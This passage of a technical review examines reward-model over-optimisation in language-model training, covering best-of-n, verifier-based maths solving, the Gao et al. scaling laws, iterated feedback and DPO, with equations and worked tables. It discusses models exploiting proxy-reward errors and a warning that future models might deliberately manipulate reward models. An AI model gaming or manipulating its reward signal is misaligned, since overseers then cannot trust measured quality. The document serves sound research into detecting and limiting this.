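The final summarisers therefore stayed within the range of KL divergence that the labellers had covered. Stiennon and colleagues did not publish a matching reinforcement learning curve for the new reward models, so it is unclear whether the extra comparisons moved the peak or only made it safer to work below it.

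They also had people judge summaries chosen by best-of-n, with up to 2,048 samples (6.6 nats, d ≈ 2.6). They compared three reward models with ROUGE, an older automatic score that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. Optimising for ROUGE appeared to peak sooner than optimising for any of the reward models, and at a substantially lower preference rate. The pattern of improvement followed by decline therefore isn't limited to neural reward models.

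When best-of-n and reinforcement learning reached the same average reward, labellers judged the two methods' summaries about equally good, but reinforcement learning had moved further from the starting model. A peak measured in nats for one method therefore does not apply to the other.

### Grade-school mathematics

The second experiment used mathematics problems, whose answers can be marked right or wrong, instead of people's opinions. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 7,500 training problems and 1,000 test problems that take two to eight steps of simple arithmetic. The researchers trained one language model to write solutions and another, the verifier, to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. The verifier, which serves as the reward model, learned from 100 sampled solutions to each training problem,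 labelled only by whether the final answer was right.

At test time, Cobbe and colleagues used best-of-n to choose among many solutions to each problem. With a 6-billion-parameter verifier, accuracy improved up to 400 solutions per problem and then started to fall. They suggest that the risk of finding "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier" eventually outweighs the benefits of a wider search. They used 100 solutions in most other experiments because that captured most of the gain with a modest amount of computation.

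Cobbe and colleagues also found that a large solution-writing model with a small verifier did much better than a small model with a large verifier, which fits this explanation. They infer that verifiers may often rely on fairly coarse heuristics, and a wide search is more likely to find a wrong solution that satisfies those heuristics.

Errors by the verifier are in fact necessary for a decline. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model which ranks every pair of answers correctly is optimal for best-of-n, whatever the number of samples. But the errors can be very rare. Suppose that for some hard problem a fraction c of the solutions are correct, and a fraction f are wrong but score higher than any correct one. All other wrong solutions score lower than the correct ones. Best-of-n then succeeds if the sample contains at least one correct solution and none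 that fools the verifier, which has probability

$$(1-f)^n - (1-f-c)^n$$

With c = 1 in 100 and f = 1 in 10,000, the results are as follows.

| Solutions sampled | Success rate | Success rate if no solution fools the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62.8% | 63.4% |
| 200 | 84.9% | 86.6% |
| 400 | 94.4% | 98.2% |
| 800 | 92.3% | 100.0% |
| 3,200 | 72.6% | 100.0% |

The peak is at about 460 solutions. This is an extreme case of the condition that Yano and colleagues identified, in which scores vary more among wrong answers than among correct ones. It also shows why extrapolating from small samples is risky. Up to 200 solutions the two columns differ by less than two percentage points, which a test on 1,000 such problems could barely detect, but at 3,200 they differ by 27 points.

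### How precise the figure of 400 is

Cobbe and colleagues plotted accuracy against the number of solutions, but described the decline only in words and did not list every number of solutions they tried. If they doubled the number each time, the settings next to 400 were 200 and 800, and the true peak could lie anywhere between them. That is a fourfold range in compute, although d, which compresses the scale, rises only from about 2.1 to 2.4.

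With 1,000 test problems, each measured accuracy has a standard error of up to 1.6 percentage points. Using the same problems at every setting makes the comparisons more precise, but if the curve is nearly flat around its top, the highest measured accuracy could still be at the wrong setting. The figure of 400 also comes from one verifier, one solution-writing model and one set of problems. The verifier was trained on only 100 solutions per problem, so the larger searches found rarer high-scoring solutions than its training data contained.

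The researchers could keep using larger samples by taking a vote among the top-ranked solutions to choose the final answer, instead of relying on the single highest score. With 100 solutions, the best results came from counting the votes of the top three to five, and with 3,200, from counting those of roughly the top 30. A wrong solution that the verifier scores too highly can then win only if other highly ranked solutions give the same answer.

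### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Few researchers have repeated the summarisation experiment with people as judges, partly because of the cost, which also led Gao and colleagues to use a gold reward model instead. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adds that people cannot supply scores quickly enough to follow a training run, and that nearly all earlier studies of over-optimisation were synthetic. Its own more realistic experiment used the language model GPT-4o in place of people to compare saved versions of the model being trained.

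Where recent studies did use human ratings, they applied little pressure or tested few levels of it. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, forecast how much human-rated quality will improve when a developer gives more weight to outputs with high proxy rewards. In terms of d, their forecast is a parabola:

$$\text{gain in human rating} \approx A\,d + B\,d^2$$

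A is √2 times the correlation between the proxy reward and the human rating, multiplied by the standard deviation of the human rating. B is a correction for curvature. Both were estimated from 30% of the rated examples in each data set, and the forecast was tested on the other 70%. Across human ratings of summaries, translations and stories, the forecast with both A and B was more accurate than one with A alone.

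If B is negative, the parabola has a peak, which for A = 1 and B = −1 is at d = 0.5, or 0.25 nats. Choi and colleagues interpret a negative B as a sign that gains are slowing, not as a forecast of decline. They checked the equation only up to 0.10 nats, a smaller divergence than that from choosing the better of two samples (0.19 nats). They also fine-tuned a language model to test the forecast on real training. The gain, as scored by a reward model, was about half of what the idealised calculation gave at the same KL divergence.

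*Z-Reward* (2026) describes stronger optimisation of an image generator against a learned reward. The reward rose steadily during training, and in a blind comparison people preferred the optimised generator to its starting point by a net 41.3%. This confirms a real improvement, but comparing two models cannot show whether quality peaked between them or would fall with more training.

Checking mathematics answers costs less than having people judge summaries, and some recent results resemble those of Cobbe and colleagues. *AgentV-RL* (2026) reports best-of-n accuracy for several verifiers at three values of n. On problems from China's university entrance exam, accuracy with an older verifier, Math-Shepherd, fell from 43.1% to 41.4% and then 39.3%. It rose from 50.9% to 54.3% with the newer Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, and from 54.5% to 57.4% with a 4-billion-parameter verifier trained by the paper's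 new method. Accuracy may peak at a larger n with better verifiers, or have no peak that matters in practice, but three values are too few to tell. Results on AIME, a harder competition, are even less informative, since Math-Shepherd's rise from 30.0% to 36.7% and fall back to 30.0% was a difference of two problems out of 30.

Automatic correctness checks are also imperfect gold rewards. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that unit tests can miss unusual cases in a program and that mathematics checkers often accept only some of the valid answers. Cobbe and colleagues had a related problem with their labels, since some solutions reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

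Such errors matter more on hard problems. Suppose a checker passes every correct solution and 1% of wrong ones. If half of a model's solutions are correct, about 1% of those that pass are wrong, but if only one in 100 is correct, about half of those that pass are wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found this pattern in mathematical training data, where the more attempts a model had needed before a solution passed the checker, the more likely that solution was to be wrong. Human experts established this by rechecking solutions that had passed. Language models given the same task underestimated the checker's error rate.

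## The 2022 scaling laws for best-of-n and reinforcement learning

A reward model is a less trustworthy gold standard than a person or a correctness check, but it can score as many answers as researchers like. Gao and colleagues used one to collect enough measurements to fit equations for the whole rise and fall of the gold reward. Many later studies of over-optimisation have copied their setup.

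### The experiment

The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that trained language models to follow instructions. The researchers sampled pairs of answers to the same prompt and always marked the one with the higher gold reward as better. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which they used 90,000 to train the proxy reward models and kept the rest for checking. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers left out two smaller ones that did little better than chance.

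Most runs optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters. The reinforcement learning runs used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much the model changes in each update, and most of them set the KL penalty to zero. The gold reward was scaled to have a variance of one, so a gold reward of 1 is one standard deviation above the starting model's average.

Best-of-n does not need a separate experiment for every n. The researchers drew the largest number of answers once, then calculated what smaller samples would have produced on average. If N answers are ranked by proxy reward from 1 (worst) to N (best), the answer with rank i is the best of a random subset of size n with probability

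$$\binom{i-1}{n-1}\Big/\binom{N}{n}$$

Weighting each answer's gold reward by this probability and summing gives the expected gold reward for best-of-n. The method is precise at small n, but at n = N there is only one possible subset, so the last point on the curve depends on a single answer per prompt. All the points are also computed from the same answers, so the curve looks smoother than it would if each point were measured independently.

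### Two equations and their peaks

For best-of-n, the gold reward followed a parabola in d, the square root of the KL divergence:

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

For reinforcement learning, a logarithm replaces the second d:

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The researchers fitted the coefficients α and β separately for each method. This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty, which is also usually written β.

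The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R(d^*) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

(The caption to the researchers' chart of predicted maximum scores gives the formula α/2β, which is the peak's location and not its height.) For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β log d, so

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta d^*$$

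The height is βd* because the bracket α − β log d equals β at the peak.

With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which corresponds to about 1,400 samples, and its height there is 1.25. With α = 1 and β = 1/3, also invented, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e² ≈ 7.4, or about 55 nats, with a height of 2.46.

Errors in the coefficients affect the two peaks very differently. In best-of-n, the KL divergence at the peak is proportional to (α/β)², so underestimating β by 10% always raises it by about 23%. In reinforcement learning, it depends exponentially on α/β, and the same error can double it. The table shows the KL divergence at each peak, in nats, for several invented values of α/β.

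| Method | α/β | Peak | Peak if β is 10% lower | Peak if β is 10% higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 5 | 6.25 | 7.7 | 5.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2 | 7.4 | 11.5 | 5.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3 | 55 | 106 | 32 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4 | 403 | 981 | 195 |

The error grows as the peak gets farther away, so the reinforcement learning equation is least reliable for the best reward models, whose peaks are farthest out. Best-of-n looks safer partly because its distance in nats grows only logarithmically with the number of samples. Moving its peak from 6.25 to 7.7 nats raises the number of samples from about 1,400 to 6,100.

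Small mistakes about where the peak is lose little reward, because both curves are nearly flat at the top. With the invented coefficients, stopping best-of-n at 7.7 nats loses about 1% of the peak gold reward, and stopping reinforcement learning at 106 nats loses about 7%. A larger mistake can lose the entire gain. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero where log d = α/β, which is 403 nats if the ratio is 3, and a developer who believed the ratio was 4 would stop at exactly that point.

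### The test at 60,000 samples

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n equation when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran an experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the gold reward followed the equation well. They call this a true advance prediction, which is much stronger evidence than a good fit to existing data because nobody could have adjusted the equation to match the new measurements.

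The test covered 60 times as many samples, but d rose only from 2.4 to 3.2. How informative it was depends on the proxy. With α = 1 and β = 0.3, the peak is at 2.8 nats and the predicted gold reward falls from 0.66 at n = 1,000 to 0.16 at n = 60,000. That is a large drop, but the start of the decline would already have been visible in the original data. With β = 0.2 instead, the peak is just past 1,000 samples and the predicted gold reward falls only from 1.25 to 1.16, so a curve that levelled off at 1.25 would be wrong by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The researchers show the comparison in a chart and give no numerical error.

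The most demanding test of the equation is to predict a peak that nobody has yet seen and then find it by measurement. Only some proxies could have provided this test, because the peak lies between the old limit and the new one only if α/β is between about 4.9 and 6.3.

The evidence for the reinforcement learning equation is weaker. Gao and colleagues fitted its coefficients to the early part of each curve and compared the extrapolation with the rest, but they state in the conference version of their paper that they had seen all the data before they chose the equation. The test shows that two coefficients estimated early can describe the later part of a curve once the equation is known.

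The researchers also tried d(α − β log(1 + d)), which behaves better near zero, but it extrapolated substantially worse. Such equations can differ widely even when they agree at some points. For example, suppose the gold reward is 1.00 at d = 1 and 1.90 at d = 3 (1 and 9 nats). Three different equations can pass exactly through both points.

| Equation | Gold reward at d = 2 | Predicted peak (nats) | Predicted gold reward at 55 nats |
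|---|---|---|---|
| d(α − βd) | 1.63 | 10 | −1.3 |
| d(α − β log(1 + d)) | 1.57 | 23 | 1.8 |
| d(α − β log d) | 1.54 | 55 | 2.5 |

Between the two measurements, the equations differ by at most about 0.1, but their peaks range from 10 to 55 nats. A developer with data only up to 9 nats would need very precise measurements to choose among them. Gao and colleagues could choose because their runs went further.

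### Where the reinforcement learning equation breaks down

The slope of the reinforcement learning equation, α − β − β log d, becomes infinite as d approaches zero. No real training run can improve infinitely fast at the start, and the researchers say the equation probably does not hold there.

The researchers considered a third form, d(α − βd^γ), which has a finite slope at zero but needs another coefficient. The best fits had small values of γ, for which this form is close to the logarithmic one, because (d^γ − 1)/γ approaches log d as γ approaches zero. They kept the logarithmic form, which has two coefficients.

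The researchers found that they could use the same α for reward models of every size and vary only β. At d = 1 the logarithm is zero and the gold reward equals α, so all the fitted curves pass through the same point. Below d = 1 the logarithm is negative, so a larger β gives a higher gold reward. Smaller reward models have a larger β, so the equation implies that very light optimisation works better with a worse reward model. This is implausible, which is another reason not to use the equation below a KL divergence of about 1 nat.

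### Larger proxies peak later

In both methods, β fell smoothly and roughly logarithmically as the proxy reward model's parameter count grew, so the gold reward peaked at a larger KL divergence. In reinforcement learning, where α barely changed, a modest reduction in β moves the peak much further out. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves it from 20 to 106 nats.

With these trends, one can predict the peak for a reward model that nobody has trained, but this adds a second extrapolation to the first. If β falls by the same amount for every tenfold increase in size, it eventually reaches zero, and as it approaches zero the predicted peak moves infinitely far away. So either the trend must change before then or the equation must fail.

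The largest proxies are also the most likely to have peaks outside the tested range. For best-of-n, a peak lies below 10 nats only if α/β is less than about 6.3. Gao and colleagues plotted each proxy's curve but did not tabulate the coefficients or say in the text which curves were still rising at the end. They calculated the maximum gold rewards for all sizes from the fitted equation, so a maximum for one of the largest proxies should count as measured only if its plotted curve visibly turns down.

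The experiment probably makes large proxies look better than they would in practice. In the conference version, Gao and colleagues point out that the experiment gives only a lower bound on over-optimisation, and that the underestimate is likely to worsen as the proxy approaches the size of the gold reward model. A proxy with 3 billion parameters has to imitate a similar network with 6 billion, which is presumably easier than imitating people. The setup also leaves out the mismatch between the labels and what people intend. However, the researchers saw visually similar curves in WebGPT, another OpenAI project, which trained a model to answer questions.

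*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) points out that a larger reward model isn't always available, since developers usually build reward models from language models that have already been trained extensively. More preference data also helped, but α and β changed less cleanly with the amount of data than with the number of parameters. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) instead relates the height of the peak to the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

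Gao and colleagues also suspected that two reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons would withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of their size and amount of training data. They found only weak evidence for this. If the relationship were reliable, developers could use an ordinary accuracy test to estimate how far to optimise.

The size of the language model mattered less. The researchers compared models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, using the same small proxy for both. The larger model started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold rewards. The researchers had expected the larger model to exploit the proxy's errors sooner. Repeating the comparison with a 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results, but two sizes of language model are too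 few to establish a trend.

### The proxy reward was harder to predict

Developers can always see the proxy reward during training, but the gold reward is available only in the experiment. A reliable equation for the proxy reward would therefore be useful, since a departure from it might be a sign of trouble, but Gao and colleagues could not find one.

For best-of-n, the proxy reward rose almost linearly, but a straight line fitted it badly because the curve bends slightly downwards. When the researchers fitted the gold reward equations to the proxy reward instead, the extrapolated values were systematically too low at higher KL divergences. This happened because a parabola keeps bending downwards, while the proxy reward eventually grew roughly in proportion to d. A forecast made this way would understate how far the proxy reward will rise above the gold reward.

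The near-straight line for best-of-n results mostly from selecting the highest of n draws. If a score is normally distributed, the expected highest of n draws, divided by d, is 1.29 standard deviations at n = 4 and 1.33 at n = 1,000. Any such score gives an almost straight line, whether or not it measures anything useful. A normal distribution would bend the line slightly upwards, so the slight downward bend observed suggests that very high proxy rewards were rarer than normal scores would produce. This fits the finding by Kwa and colleagues that reward models show little sign of heavy tails.

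### KL divergence as a measure of pressure

As in Stiennon and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement. Over-optimisation also began at a larger KL divergence. Best-of-n stays close to the starting model, and its KL divergence grows roughly with log n. In reinforcement learning, each step builds on the last. The KL divergence grew approximately with the square of the number of steps, so the distance d grew roughly in proportion to training time.

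Some changes to a language model increase the KL divergence without affecting either reward. Suppose the starting model begins one answer in 1,000 with "Certainly", and the optimised model begins every answer that way but is otherwise unchanged. The KL divergence is log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, which is as much as choosing the best of 2,700 answers produces.

Reward can also change greatly while KL divergence stays small. Suppose one in a trillion of the starting model's answers has a proxy reward above a million. Training that raises the frequency of such answers to one in 1,000 increases the average proxy reward by about 1,000 or more, but the KL divergence is only about 0.02 nats. This requires extremely heavy tails. More generally, Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, a model can reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward while its KL divergence shrinks towards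 zero. They also show that if the errors are light-tailed, weakening the KL penalty can raise the true reward without limit.

Gao and colleagues suggest the proxy reward itself as an alternative scale, since the system is directly optimised for it. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning look much more alike, though not identical, when the gold reward is plotted against the proxy reward. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, but later peaked at a higher gold reward.

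The researchers also tested whether a KL penalty delays over-optimisation. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against a proxy of the same size, with several penalty strengths. At any given KL divergence, the gold reward was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty only made training settle at a lower KL divergence, so stopping an unpenalised run early would have worked as well.

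At the same KL divergence, however, the proxy reward was higher with the penalty. This is what the penalty should achieve, because it rewards the model for raising the proxy reward with as little KL divergence as possible. But the gold reward was no higher, so the gap between the two widened. The researchers therefore switched the penalty off in their other experiments.

Lambert writes in his textbook that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL divergence, though training may need more steps. The experiment contradicts this for one setup but is not strong evidence against penalties in general. In an online discussion of the paper, Gao and colleagues said that they had seen the same behaviour in other environments but not with some other training settings. They were less confident in this result than in the paper's other results, and guessed that the cause might be the many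 extra steps a penalised run takes to reach the same KL divergence.

PPO also has an implicit penalty, which keeps each version of the model close to a recent one. This penalty slowed the growth of KL divergence from the starting model and, for reasons the researchers did not know, seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty.

### Four types of Goodhart effect

Gao and colleagues interpret α and β using the classification by Manheim and Garrabrant. Besides regressional effects, which come from noise, and extremal effects, which come from unfamiliar answers, it includes two others:

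- **Causal:** the proxy rewards something that accompanies quality without producing it. Informative answers may tend to be longer, for instance, but lengthening an answer does not make it more informative.
- **Adversarial:** the system being optimised actively manipulates the proxy.

The researchers think regressional effects reduce α, because noise makes the gold reward rise more slowly without making its curve bend. If the proxy reward rose by 1.3 for each unit of d and α were 1, noise would account for the 0.3 difference. Causal effects would look much the same in the data. The researchers attribute most of β to extremal effects, because the gold reward eventually falls. Larger reward models have a smaller β, which they interpret as greater robustness on unfamiliar answers.

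The interpretation works better for best-of-n than for reinforcement learning. In the best-of-n equation, α is the initial slope. In the reinforcement learning equation, the initial slope is infinite and α is the gold reward at d = 1, so its value depends on the unit of KL divergence. Measuring the divergence in bits rather than nats would multiply every d by 1.2. The curve and its peak would be the same, but the ratio α/β would increase by about 0.18. Because α and α/β both change with the unit, neither can by itself measure the amount of noise.

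In the online discussion, a reader doubted more generally that Goodhart effects could separate so neatly into two coefficients. Gao and colleagues replied that simple independent noise can be separated out, but conceded that the rest is "a bit blurry".

The researchers advise caution in extrapolating from their equations because of adversarial effects, in which a model deliberately manipulates the reward model. They thought their own models were not capable enough to do this, but that future systems might be. They also thought the change could be abrupt, in which case a curve fitted to weaker models would not predict it. The experiment used language models from the GPT-3 family, and models have since become far more capable, so the warning applies more strongly today.

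### Repeated rounds of feedback

Developers often try to avoid over-optimisation by periodically pausing to collect new comparisons of the language model's current answers, training a new reward model on them, and then continuing to optimise the language model. Gao and colleagues used their equation to predict how much this should help.

Suppose k rounds cover a total distance d in equal steps of d/k. If α and β stay the same, each round gains

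$$\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right)$$

Since log(d/k) = log d − log k, adding up the k rounds gives

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta d \log k$$

The last term, βd log k, is the benefit of repeated feedback. It depends on β and leaves the contribution of α unchanged, so Gao and colleagues expect new feedback to reduce extremal effects but not the loss from noise.

For the invented values α = 1, β = 1/3 and d = 7.4, the gold reward is 2.46 with one round, 4.17 with two, 5.17 with three and 5.88 with four, so each additional round adds less. If every round instead continued to its own peak, each would add 2.46, and four would give 9.85 at a total distance of nearly 30.

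The prediction cannot hold for very large k, as the researchers acknowledge. Because log k has no upper limit, dividing a fixed distance into enough rounds would produce any gold reward, however high. This happens because the equation's slope is infinite at zero distance, where each new round starts. Under the alternative equation with log(1 + d) and the same coefficients, the total could never exceed αd, which is 7.4 in this example.

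The calculation also assumes that each new reward model has the same α and β as the last, and that distances add up, so that two rounds of d = 2 take the model to d = 4.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of feedback in a similar synthetic setup. Their gold reward model had 7 billion parameters, their main proxies had 70 million and the language model had 410 million. In each round they collected comparisons of the current model's answers to 1,000 prompts, trained a new proxy and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. They repeated most configurations with eight random seeds.

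Their best procedure combined the comparisons from all the rounds so far and restarted training from the original language model each time. The gold reward improved with every round, and the gap between proxy and gold rewards narrowed. In the first round the gold reward collapsed beyond about 200 nats and became negative, but in the fourth it stayed positive. The gains shrank after the third round, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

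This supports the general claim that new feedback reduces over-optimisation, but not the explanation behind βd log k, because distances do not accumulate across rounds when the language model returns to its starting point. If α and β had stayed constant, the fourth round would have repeated the first. It did better, so the reward models must have improved. Part of the improvement came from having more data. But training each proxy on only the latest comparisons, which kept the amount of data constant, also gave much better results than the first round, so comparisons of more recent answers helped too.

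Wolf and colleagues also tried continuing from the previous round's language model, which is closer to what the equation describes, but this procedure performed worst. The model over-optimised in each of the first two rounds, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Its answers had also become less varied, so later training had a narrower range of answers to learn from. As a compromise, they started each round from a blend of the weights before and after the previous round. This improved steadily but did not catch up with restarting.

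The failure does not refute the equation, because the rounds ran past their peaks and the equation allows a long enough round to reduce the gold reward. The failure does show that a new reward model may not undo the damage from an earlier one. Wolf and colleagues did not fit βd log k to their results. A fair test would continue from the previous model but stop each round before its peak. They also stress early stopping when training does not restart from the original model.

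## Direct preference training and the choice between curves

Many developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on comparisons. The best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Quality can still rise and then fall as the model moves away from its starting point. Two equations that describe this curve equally well give different predictions beyond the data.

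### A reward model inside the language model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) builds on the exact solution to the KL-penalised problem, which gives each answer's probability in terms of its reward. Solving it for the reward instead gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

where π is the trained model, π_ref is the starting model and Z(x) is the factor that makes the probabilities for prompt x sum to one. Any trained model therefore has an implicit reward, which is high for answers it has become more likely to give. The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences in reward, so Z(x) cancels. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the loss is

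$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Training minimises the average loss over a fixed set of comparisons, without drawing any new answers from the model. Lambert notes that people often overlook that DPO is still learning a reward model.

A small β allows training to change the relative probabilities of answers by very large factors. Suppose people prefer one answer to another 90% of the time, or odds of nine to one. The loss is then lowest when training has multiplied the ratio of the two answers' probabilities by 9 to the power 1/β. That factor is 81 for β = 0.5, which the DPO paper used for summarisation, and about 3.5 billion for the paper's default of β = 0.1. If the data contain only one judgement of the pair, the observed preference rate is 100%, and the loss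 keeps falling however large the ratio becomes.

The loss also does not measure what happens to all other answers. Suppose the starting model gives the preferred answer 20% of the time and the rejected one 10% of the time. If training cuts these to 2% and 0.1%, the ratio of preferred to rejected rises from 2 to 20 and the loss falls. But answers that nobody compared now make up 97.9% of the output instead of 70%.

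*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a small network that chose paths through a branching tree. They trained it on a single comparison between two paths. DPO and two related methods all moved substantial probability onto paths outside the training data, and repeated DPO runs distributed that probability differently.

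DPO has a built-in restraint, but it weakens as training proceeds. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that near the starting point, the loss is approximately a term favouring preferred answers plus a squared term that can act as a KL penalty. The squared term matches the penalty only if the compared answers come from the current model. DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, so once the model has moved away from its starting point, the squared term mostly restrains it on answers it no longer gives.

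### Win rates during and after training

Rafailov and colleagues measured the effect on the Reddit summarisation data from Stiennon and colleagues' project. They trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons, using seven values of β and three methods:

- DPO
- IPO (identity preference optimisation), which aims for a fixed gap between the two implicit rewards instead of widening it without limit
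- SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration), which stops widening the gap once it is large enough

The gold measure was the share of 256 test prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the data set. This win rate has a standard error of up to about three percentage points.

Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased for all three methods. The smallest model reached high KL divergences and began to over-optimise almost immediately. IPO was less prone to over-optimisation, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no decline. The results appear only in charts, so the peaks can be located only roughly. Win rates declined similarly with a different model, Gemma2-2b, on data about helpfulness and harmlessness.

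With weak penalties, most runs performed best after only a quarter of one pass through the data, which is about 23,000 comparisons or 180 weight updates. The learning rate was still rising to its full value for the first 150 updates. The researchers tested only a few checkpoints per run, so the true peak could be somewhat earlier or later.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* argues that DPO's problem is overfitting to the training comparisons, which is different from exploiting a reward model. Memorising repeated examples cannot explain a decline that starts before the model has seen any comparison twice, though learning too much from individual noisy labels could.

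Ordinary training statistics were of little use for predicting the decline in win rate. For DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy at picking the preferred answer had almost no correlation with the win rate. For IPO there was a weak correlation, but only because larger models did better on both. The probability of the preferred answers fell during training even while win rates were improving, so a fall does not by itself indicate a problem. Correcting for answer length changed the curves but did not remove the decline.

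### Three equations for the same rise and fall

Rafailov and colleagues then fitted Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning equation, d(α − β log d), to win rates instead of gold rewards, where β is again a fitted coefficient. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL divergence, but about the same as that of a quadratic in d.

Because KL divergence is d², a quadratic in KL has only d² and d⁴ terms and is flat at d = 0, whereas the two better equations rise steeply from there. Their advantage is therefore evidence for plotting win rates against d, but little evidence about whether the curve needs a logarithm.

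A published set of numbers from a similar experiment shows what the tie means for the peak. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, trained 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models on the same summarisation data. They used PairRM, an automatic judge that they found agreed well with GPT-4, to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. Eight of their DPO models had these results:

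| KL divergence (nats) | 3.8 | 5.8 | 10.0 | 26.8 | 38.2 | 57.1 | 60.3 | 97.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 5.2 | 6.2 | 7.6 | 7.8 | 9.9 |
| Win rate (%) | 57.8 | 59.0 | 63.7 | 62.5 | 66.4 | 71.5 | 70.3 | 67.9 |

Chen and colleagues did not fit these equations to their results. The fits below use ordinary least squares, with an extra constant because the starting model already wins some comparisons. The last column gives each equation's prediction at d = 19.7 (388 nats), twice the largest measured d. The table includes a straight line for comparison.

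| Fitted win rate (%) | Typical error (points) | Peak (d) | Peak (nats) | Prediction at d = 19.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45.9 + 7.63d − 2.29d log d | 1.9 | 10.3 | 106 | 62% |
| 50.9 + 4.06d − 0.224d² | 1.9 | 9.1 | 82 | 44% |
| 57.3 + 0.363KL − 0.00257KL² | 1.7 | 8.4 | 71 | −188% |
| 56.4 + 1.54d | 2.3 | none | none | 87% |

The logarithmic curve and the quadratic in d have the same typical error, but one peaks just outside the measured range and the other peaks inside it. The choice of curve therefore determines whether the peak counts as extrapolated. At d = 19.7, one curve predicts that the model is still better than its starting point, and the other predicts that it is worse.

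The quadratic in KL fits best here, unlike in Rafailov and colleagues' experiment, but it predicts an impossible win rate. With 256 prompts, each measured win rate has a standard error of about three points. Noise alone could therefore explain the errors of all four equations, including the straight line.

Even the existence of a peak depends on one model, the one at 97 nats. Without that model, the logarithmic curve and the quadratic in d both bend upwards and have no maximum. Its win rate is 3.6 points below the highest one, and the standard error of that difference is about four points if the two measurements are independent.

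The disagreement between the curves hardly matters to a developer who only wants to know where to stop, because stopping at either curve's peak would lose less than half a point if the other curve were correct. It matters much more to someone who wants to know whether training to 388 nats is safe.

### Why a good fit cannot settle the matter

The two curves in d agree over the data because they bend by similar amounts there. The slope of the quadratic falls at a constant rate of 0.448 per unit of d. The slope of the logarithmic curve falls at a rate of 2.29/d, which equals 0.448 at d ≈ 5.1, near the middle of the data. Within the measured range, the other coefficients fitted by least squares offset most of the difference in bending. By d = 19.7, the logarithmic curve's rate is 0.116, about a quarter of the quadratic's.

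As a result, the curves stay within about 0.3 points of each other between the first and last measurements. Detecting a difference that small at one setting would take roughly 90,000 comparisons. At d = 19.7 the gap is 18 points, and judging one more model there on 256 prompts would probably show which curve is closer.

A measure of fit averages the errors only at tested settings, so two equations with nearly equal values there get nearly equal scores, however much they differ elsewhere. More data from the same range could eventually favour one of them, but the true curve might follow neither outside that range. For example, win rates might stop falling once the model's output is as bad as it can get, whereas both equations eventually go below zero.

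Evidence that a curve holds outside the measured range has to come from something other than its fit within that range, such as a theory of why quality declines or a successful advance prediction. Gao and colleagues made such a prediction for best-of-n. Rafailov and colleagues compared errors only on the measurements they had fitted, so their result does not show that either equation can be extrapolated for DPO.

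### Further experiments with direct methods

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) also found the same rise and fall when it compared several loss functions, using a large preference model as the gold measure. The gold score peaked at the same KL divergence for all of them, but at different values of β. A developer who changes the loss function may therefore be able to keep the same target KL divergence, but should retune β.

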